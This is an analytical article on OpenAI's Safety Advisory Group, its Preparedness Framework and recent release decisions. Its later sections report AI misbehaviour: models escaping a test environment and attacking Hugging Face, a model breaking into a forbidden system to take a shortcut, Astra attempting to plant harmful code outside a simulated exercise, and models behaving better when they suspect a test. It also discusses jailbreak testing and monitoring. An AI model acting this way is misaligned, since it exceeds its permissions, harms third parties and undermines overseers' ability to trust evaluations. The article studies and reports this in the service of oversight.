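# OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Its Role in Deployment Decisions

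## What the Safety Advisory Group is and who sits on it

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal OpenAI committee made up of leaders from different parts of the company. They review the evidence on how much harm a new AI model could do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend whether OpenAI should release it and with what protections. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

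The group dates from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy of 18 December 2023 for handling the most extreme risks from the company's models. A second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on 15 April 2025 and kept the group. Four other parties appear in the story:

- The Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2023 framework it also wrote the reports that the SAG reviews.
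- OpenAI Leadership is the framework's term for the chief executive or the chief executive's designate.
- The board of directors oversees Leadership and can reverse its decisions.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the board committee that does most of this overseeing. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, which is why the 2023 framework mentions only the board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to, described its remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI".

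### Why OpenAI created the group

In November 2023 OpenAI's board abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with its members. The board took him back under pressure from employees and Microsoft, the lead investor, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*. The framework came out about a month later. The education company DeepLearning.AI linked the two events in *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, describing OpenAI as "retrenching after its November leadership shakeup".

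However, the project began before the crisis. OpenAI (2023) described the development of a Preparedness Framework in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit on 26 October 2023, some three weeks before the firing. The crisis may have shaped the finished text, especially the passages on the board's power to overrule Leadership, but that is a guess.

OpenAI justified the policy in the 2023 framework by arguing that research on catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed, and that a safe approach required using evidence to work out in advance when it was safe to keep developing a model or to release it. It also presented the policy as one way of meeting the voluntary safety commitments it had made in July 2023.

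The SAG's job was to draw on expertise from across the company to judge how strong the specialists' evidence was and recommend what to do. OpenAI wanted the recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety, and it called a pause in deployment or development a last resort, though a potentially necessary one. The group also had to call for safety drills at least once a year, a practice OpenAI "deprioritized" in 2025.

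If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to fast-track its report while the group's chair worked with Leadership on an immediate response. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which the Preparedness team discovers a far more effective way of prompting models. New projections then show that a model due to finish training within six months will reach the highest risk level in cybersecurity. The team requests a fast track, and the SAG and the chief executive accept the evidence. Although the danger is still only a forecast, work on the model then has to stop until protections are in place that would bring the risk down a level.

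Before the SAG, OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board that checked releases. A witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (May 2026). The witness did not think the model posed a huge risk but objected to the precedent. TechCrunch counts the episode among the red flags that preceded Altman's firing. Neither version of the framework mentions the Deployment Safety Board, so it is unclear whether the SAG replaced it or worked alongside it for a time.

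### What the group has to judge

The SAG deals only with extreme outcomes. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 definition of "catastrophic risk" used the same dollar figure but a vaguer human toll, "many individuals", and explicitly included risks to human existence. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold deliberately and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. A favorable finding from the SAG is therefore little evidence of whether a model will give bad medical advice or help people run scams.

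Within that limit, the group concentrates on Tracked Categories, the areas of capability that OpenAI measures for each release the framework covers. Since 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. An area has to meet five criteria to qualify:

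- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can track the capability.
- The harm at the end of the path is severe in the defined sense.
- The danger is "net new": people could not bring about the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate once it happens, or nobody can feasibly remedy it.

The SAG helps set these boundaries as well as apply them. It reviews and approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how each capability could lead to severe harm, and it makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model.

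Each category has two thresholds. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice", someone with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards against the risk before it releases such a model, and suitable security controls while it develops one.

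Critical capability is the higher threshold. It applies to a model that opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

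In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it had one. The first was Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

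Some thresholds are much harder to test for than these. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024, and no single test score can establish that. OpenAI says that a finding on any threshold depends on test results and on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so it matters who makes that judgment.

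### Members, terms and the chair

Leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, and Leadership can reappoint them for continuity. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, including when members disagree, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. Neither version of the framework sets the number of members, a quorum or a voting rule, or reserves seats for particular departments.

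The 2023 framework said Leadership would make appointments to the group "in consultation with" the board, "as is common for important roles in general". The 2025 framework keeps the sentence on appointments but drops the reference to consultation. Its change log lists twelve points, including one on governance, but doesn't mention this omission. Leadership may still consult the board in practice.

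OpenAI does not name the members in either document, and no full list appears to be public. The one name on record is Sandhini Agarwal, whom an OpenAI spokesperson identified as chair in April 2025, in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Agarwal had then been at the company for five years and had led the group for two months. The spokesperson said that a recent reorganization had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which protections a model needed.

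A one-year term that began around February 2025 would have ended around February 2026. It is not publicly known whether Leadership reappointed Agarwal or chose someone else.

The SAG still existed in October 2026, when three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired wrote an open letter to it, the SSC and a third body called the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the three bodies that "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They did not name any of the SAG's members.

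### The dispute over the Preparedness team

More is known about the people who supply the SAG with evidence, mostly because they have changed often. Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team when the 2023 framework came out, according to KION546's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models*. OpenAI moved Madry to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then left the post in the spring of 2025 to become what Candela called "an intern" on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work. By May 2026 the team had a head again, Dylan Scandinaro, according to TechCrunch's coverage of the Musk case.

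In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president role (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Mia Glaese, the vice president, according to a Wired report relayed by Gizmodo. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

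In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and the company called the change streamlining ahead of a stock market listing. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report on 17 August and added OpenAI's denial the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

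Constantin points out that nobody disputes that different senior people are responsible for different subjects. The two accounts disagree over whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI's statement, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention a head of Preparedness, so it leaves open what happened to Scandinaro's post.

This matters to the SAG because the group works from other people's reports. The 2023 framework made one team, Preparedness, responsible for bringing the information together. The team sent a monthly report to the SAG, Leadership and the board, forecast how risks would grow, watched for dangers outside the listed categories and could trigger the fast track. The 2025 framework never mentions the team. It provides for a Capabilities Report, which gives the SAG a model's test results, and a Safeguards Report, which sets out the planned protections, but it does not specify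 which staff write them. Splitting up the team would therefore not violate the 2025 framework.

Dividing the work by subject could still leave a gap, because some dangers span several subjects. OpenAI warns in its 2025 framework that a model with strong hacking skills, if it could also act on its own for long periods, might evade the company's monitoring and weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. A biology lead could write a sound report on such a model without asking whether the monitoring the report relied on would work. Somebody has to compare the reports. Under the structure OpenAI described in August 2026, that job falls either to Jain, to whom all the subject leads report, or to the SAG itself.

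## How a release decision passes through the group, and what changed in 2025

The SAG reviews a release only if the framework covers it, and the SAG decides doubtful cases. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the framework covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a High or Critical threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release outside the company, as well as AI agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they are a big step beyond earlier systems. The SAG can also review an old model again if its conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or lets customers fine-tune it.

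Minor updates face fewer requirements. A smaller model derived from one that did not reach the High capability threshold normally needs no extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to think its capabilities have increased sharply.

### The Capabilities Report

A covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The biology tests, for instance, cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and check whether the model can help with laboratory problems.

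To estimate what a skilled attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI runs the tests on a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, using the most powerful settings and the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even this result as a minimum, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

Staff compile the results into the Capabilities Report. The SAG can then do one of three things:

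- find that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend the matching safeguards
- find that it has not, and recommend no further action
- ask for a "deep dive", which can include probing by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators

A model that exceeds the preset scores isn't automatically classified as High capability, because the SAG also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The SAG can also order a deep dive on a model that scored low.

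### The Safeguards Report

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or looks likely to, staff work out how it could lead to severe harm if released as planned. They match each route to harm with one or more safeguards, then decide how to measure each safeguard and what result it must achieve. The Safeguards Report describes the routes to harm, the safeguards, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the information.

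OpenAI considers the danger from malicious users separately from the danger of a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own. For malicious users, it can argue that the model will not help them, that monitors will catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each argument needs its own evidence. Testers might check the model's refusals by trying to trick it into helping, and check the monitoring by seeing how many accounts they can open without detection.

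OpenAI can argue that a model won't cause harm through misalignment because it can't carry out the harm alone, it reliably follows human values or instructions, overseers would stop it, or it lacks the necessary access. One suggested test of the overseers is to have a human pose as the AI agent and misbehave, to see whether the monitors notice. OpenAI offers all of these as examples and does not commit to using any particular one.

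The requirements at High also differ by category. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires protections against misuse before an external release, plus security controls to stop theft of the model. In cybersecurity, it adds protections against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. For AI self-improvement, the only specific requirement is security controls.

The SAG compares the safeguards with the model's capabilities and the threat model, and considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk would be acceptable, and staff set the threshold for each safeguard while preparing the case, so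 the recommendation depends heavily on the SAG's judgment.

### Who makes the final decision

The recommendation and the reasons for it go to Leadership, which can accept or reject them. Leadership decides whether the release goes ahead and accepts any residual risk on OpenAI's behalf.

OpenAI's framework requires a model at High to have adequate safeguards before release, and makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they are adequate. But it also lets Leadership overrule the SAG. If the group found the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive disagreed, the chief executive would prevail, and OpenAI could still say it had followed the framework.

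Both versions of the framework let Leadership make decisions without the SAG's participation, and both add that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by drawing out the discussion. The word "filibuster" suggests that OpenAI was worried about delay, but the clause is much broader. It sets no waiting period and is not limited to emergencies. Read literally, it would let the chief executive release a covered model that the SAG had not reviewed.

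A fast track already exists for emergencies. The 2025 framework no longer specifies that the Preparedness team requests it, only that "we" can.

The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review Leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the committee before releasing a model, so a reversal could come after the public has access. That would matter most for published weights, which OpenAI could not take back.

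For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary. It doesn't promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, but employees can request a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information.

### How the 2023 process differed

The 2023 process was based on a scorecard, on which the Preparedness team rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each risk category, once without its safety measures and once with them. The rules were still in place in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) cited the 2023 framework in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

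| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | During development and before every covered release, with no fixed computing trigger |
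| Evidence for the SAG | Scorecard and monthly report | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
| Condition for release | A score of "medium" or lower in every category, with safety measures in place | For models at High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Threat models | The Preparedness team keeps the risk levels current and proposes changes | The SAG reviews and approves the threat models |
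| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and other documents without having to ask | Visibility into processes, and reports on demand |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the scorecard tests, as often as the SAG specifies | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | OpenAI "deprioritizes" them |
| Decisions without the SAG | Leadership may make them | Leadership may make them |

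The condition for release changed most. In the 2025 change log, OpenAI called it a "flawed approach" to judge safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model. It didn't explain the flaw, but a fairly obvious one is that a low score may show only that the model refuses the questions in that test. If a model knows how to help make a pathogen and OpenAI trains it to refuse, it will do badly on the test, but someone with a new trick could still get the information. The test would also miss protections outside the model, such as identity checks on customers, which could make a well-protected release look more dangerous than it was. Tests of protected models under the 2023 framework were meant to account for the worst known case, but that doesn't help with protections outside the model.

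The 2023 rule was still easier to check. If OpenAI had released a model that it rated "high" after safety measures, anyone reading the scorecard could have seen the breach. There's no equivalent check on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But the 2023 rule was less strict than it looks, because OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" and said that limiting a model to trusted customers might be enough to lower its score to "medium".

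OpenAI wrote that it dropped the "low" and "medium" labels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That explanation is strange for "medium", which had been the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model.

OpenAI's broader reasons are more convincing. It argued that until 2025 its models were too weak to cause severe harm in the tracked areas even without safeguards, so measuring capabilities had been enough. It now expected models that would be dangerous without safeguards, so it needed a way to evaluate the safeguards too. It also wanted automated tests because advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's public summary of the changes, presents the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard under a new name. OpenAI acknowledged that its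 two reports parallel those in the policy of its competitor Anthropic.

OpenAI says it replaced yearly drills with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. It gives no reason in its change log for ending the monthly reports, the automatic delivery of documents to the board or the compulsory audits of capability tests. OpenAI may still do some of these things voluntarily. It still requires outside auditors to check the security controls for High models, and the SAG may seek independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives.

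The rule on dangerous models still in development also changed. In 2023, OpenAI could develop a model rated "critical" further only if safety measures had brought it down to "high" or the work made it safer. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document details such controls for High but not for Critical, so OpenAI put off defining the Critical controls, the hardest part of the rule, until it was closer to needing them.

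### One model under both versions

A scenario in the 2023 framework shows how much the choice of categories matters. In it, OpenAI has just trained a model that rates "high" in persuasion, meaning it can change minds as effectively as a person who sways a whole country. Such a model could dramatically affect elections.

The Preparedness team puts the rating in its monthly report, and the SAG's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI then can't release the model until safety measures bring the score down to "medium", and it has to protect the model against theft, including by foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes measures, the SAG agrees, and the chair takes the plan to Leadership. The board gets all the documents and lets Leadership's approval stand. OpenAI releases the model only after further tests put the protected model at "medium" and, if it can find qualified auditors, an outside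 audit confirms that score.

Under the 2025 framework, the same model would still go to the SAG, because it is a frontier model meant for release. But the Capabilities Report would cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model was below the High threshold in all three, the SAG could recommend no further action, even if the model was highly persuasive.

OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other policies, including the Model Spec (its public description of how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These may well reduce the harm, but none requires a finding from the SAG before release. Skill at manipulating people still counts toward "long-range autonomy", an area that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, to the extent that a model needs that skill to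 carry out an attack.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that many persuasion risks need solutions across society and that the category didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The second point is probably right, because a stolen election is a grave harm but is hard to express as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That difficulty could equally be a reason to widen the definition.

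### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The 2025 framework also has a clause for a problem that the 2023 version did not address. Another developer might release a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Attackers could then go to that model instead, and OpenAI's own restrictions would prevent less harm. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

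- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition rules out copying the least careful company, but it is easy to meet if that company has almost no safeguards. Most of the protection therefore comes from the judgment about overall risk, and the clause does not specify who makes that judgment.

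Rivals' models can affect a decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. The SAG considers the existing risk from other companies' deployments every time it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that part of its review. A competitor's release could make the group more willing to approve a model, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that anything had changed.

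### The rules since 2025

OpenAI adopted the Preparedness Framework voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act now requires frontier developers to have such a policy, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to meet its obligations under the European rules and a California law on frontier AI, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

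OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold for concern, since it includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also brings back persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation". The highly persuasive model in the 2023 scenario would therefore be OpenAI's concern again, though with little immediate effect. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no risk levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

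The SAG has a modest role in this document. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform that record "as available and appropriate". Outside experts may help the group assess a proposed release. The section on who is responsible for managing risk doesn't mention the SAG. It assigns compliance in California to one OpenAI company and compliance in the EU to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risks there. For more on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that contains the "filibuster" clause.

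The group also has less say over changes to the newer document than over changes to the Preparedness Framework. It reviews every proposed change to the Framework and makes a recommendation. For the newer document, it is one of seven parties that may propose updates, and OpenAI's legal department decides which ones are necessary. Material changes to the newer document go to the SSC and the Irish board.

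OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans to "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document dating mostly from 2023.

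The August announcement doesn't mention the SAG, and some of the new safeguards work too fast for a committee to be involved. For example, if OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes a framework for OpenAI's new training practices that the company was still working on. This may be the promised rewrite or a separate document, and it is unclear whether a third version of the Preparedness Framework has appeared since. In the meantime, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It wants structured safety documentation before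 any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives rewards for good results.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary of the guidelines, a team member who did not write the safety case prepares a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any one of them can veto the run, a power the SAG does not have over releases. The SSC is among the internal oversight bodies that get access to the documents. The summary does not mention the SAG, so the group has no confirmed role in training decisions.

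## What the group's published record shows

The SAG's own papers are not public. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning, but only inside the company. Outsiders have to assemble the record from news reports, company posts and system cards, the documents OpenAI publishes with a model to report its safety tests. The cards have gaps; the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, doesn't cover the Pro version. OpenAI also often writes "we" when it reports a decision, which could mean the SAG, Leadership or the staff who ran the tests.

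### GPT-4o and the rushed tests

GPT-4o, announced on 13 May 2024, was an early test of the 2023 framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

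OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August, about three months after the model's launch. According to the card, the SAG recommended rating the model "borderline medium" for persuasion and low in the other three categories. The 2023 rules allowed a release at medium, so GPT-4o qualified for release.

The rating may well have been correct, and GPT-4o looks very weak by current standards. The employees objected to the order of events. If a company sets the launch date first, a group reviewing test results has little time to question them or ask for more.

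### Biology and open weights in 2025

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and operate a virtual computer for its user. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

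OpenAI made the same choice a few weeks later for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. In that case the SAG's role is on record, because OpenAI's system card for a later coding model mentions the group's recommendation to treat gpt-5-thinking as High.

The open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were harder to safeguard because anyone could download and retrain them, so OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals, monitoring or account bans. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

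The ordinary version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored below the High thresholds. OpenAI then retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as a well-funded attacker might, using biology tasks with web browsing for one version and hacking challenges for another. The SAG reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach High in either area. They also did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was below High. On most of the biology tests, other companies' open models already came close to the retrained version's scores.

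This is one of the clearest SAG findings OpenAI has published, because the card gives the question, the evidence and the answer. It also shows the SAG looking beyond the product as shipped. The finding's main weakness is that it depends on the retraining methods of 2025, while the weights will still be available when people have better methods.

OpenAI has not said whether the SAG asked for the July delay.

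### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

By late 2025 OpenAI expected its models to reach the High capability threshold in cybersecurity soon. Scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company was planning as though each new model could reach the threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex had not yet reached it.

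OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in the system card, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. It deployed the model with safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

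The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the California law that requires large AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish. The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework's safeguards column reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", followed by "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition.

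OpenAI replied that the requirement's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the requirement as applying only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed the finding.

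OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The neighboring column describes the risk that a model might get around sandboxing or monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If the misalignment safeguards exist to address that danger, it makes sense to require them only when it is present. A later table on long-range autonomy is less help to either side. It lists a "misalignment" safeguards report only as a "potential response" if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, and it doesn't make clear whether the model must have long-range autonomy first.

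The Midas Project still seems to have the stronger argument about the wording. A reader would look for the requirements in the safeguards column, and OpenAI put other conditions there, such as "for external deployment". If OpenAI wanted this rule to depend on autonomy, it could have said so there.

The factual half of OpenAI's defense is also hard to check, because without a threshold for long-range autonomy, the SAG had no fixed standard to apply. OpenAI advertised the same model as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and "complex execution". That is consistent with its defense, since finishing a long programming job is much easier than running an entire cyberattack unaided, but it shows how much depended on the group's judgment. The SAG's finding supported OpenAI's case that an entire class of safeguards wasn't required.

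### Astra and the pauses of 2026

Astra, released as GPT-6 Astra, is the most important case so far, as OpenAI's first Critical model. The company slowed its work in several stages:

- After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra.
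- On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs involving Astra.
- On 28 August, it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later.

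Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that the August announcement could be the first time any leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. In February, Anthropic had dropped a broader commitment to pause.

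The pauses had different causes. OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed the version OpenAI released in September. The Critical rules most clearly affected the smaller jobs. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that a "significant number" were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring also added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

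### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's benchmarks were less useful than they first appeared. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra's top success rate on that test was 31.5%, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

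OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the stronger evidence, which came from longer trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, although the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and took up to 12 hours to gain full control.

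An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, and its choice of the stricter one counts in its favor.

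OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, and found it below High in AI self-improvement. The evidence for the second finding included a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, below the score OpenAI had set as a sign of High capability.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI's main published figure on misuse comes from a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the prompts with automated attackers instructed to defeat its GPT models, and it expected the older models to do badly. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to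 check that Astra had learned to resist more than the jailbreaks it was trained on.

OpenAI measured the 8.5% failure rate by testing refusals alone. That rate would still be too high if refusals were the only protection, since an attacker can keep trying. The released product also has classifiers that look for dangerous content, limits on suspicious accounts, and vetted access to the most advanced cyber features. Four private testing companies attacked the system and were told which layers had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company says it has addressed them.

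The evidence on misalignment was more uneven. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut that required breaking into a system outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in about 55% of cases, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, monitors flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for the older model.

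The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a more worrying result from a similar test, which put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so AISI could not tell whether it would act the same way in reality. This uncertainty also weakens OpenAI's favorable results, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

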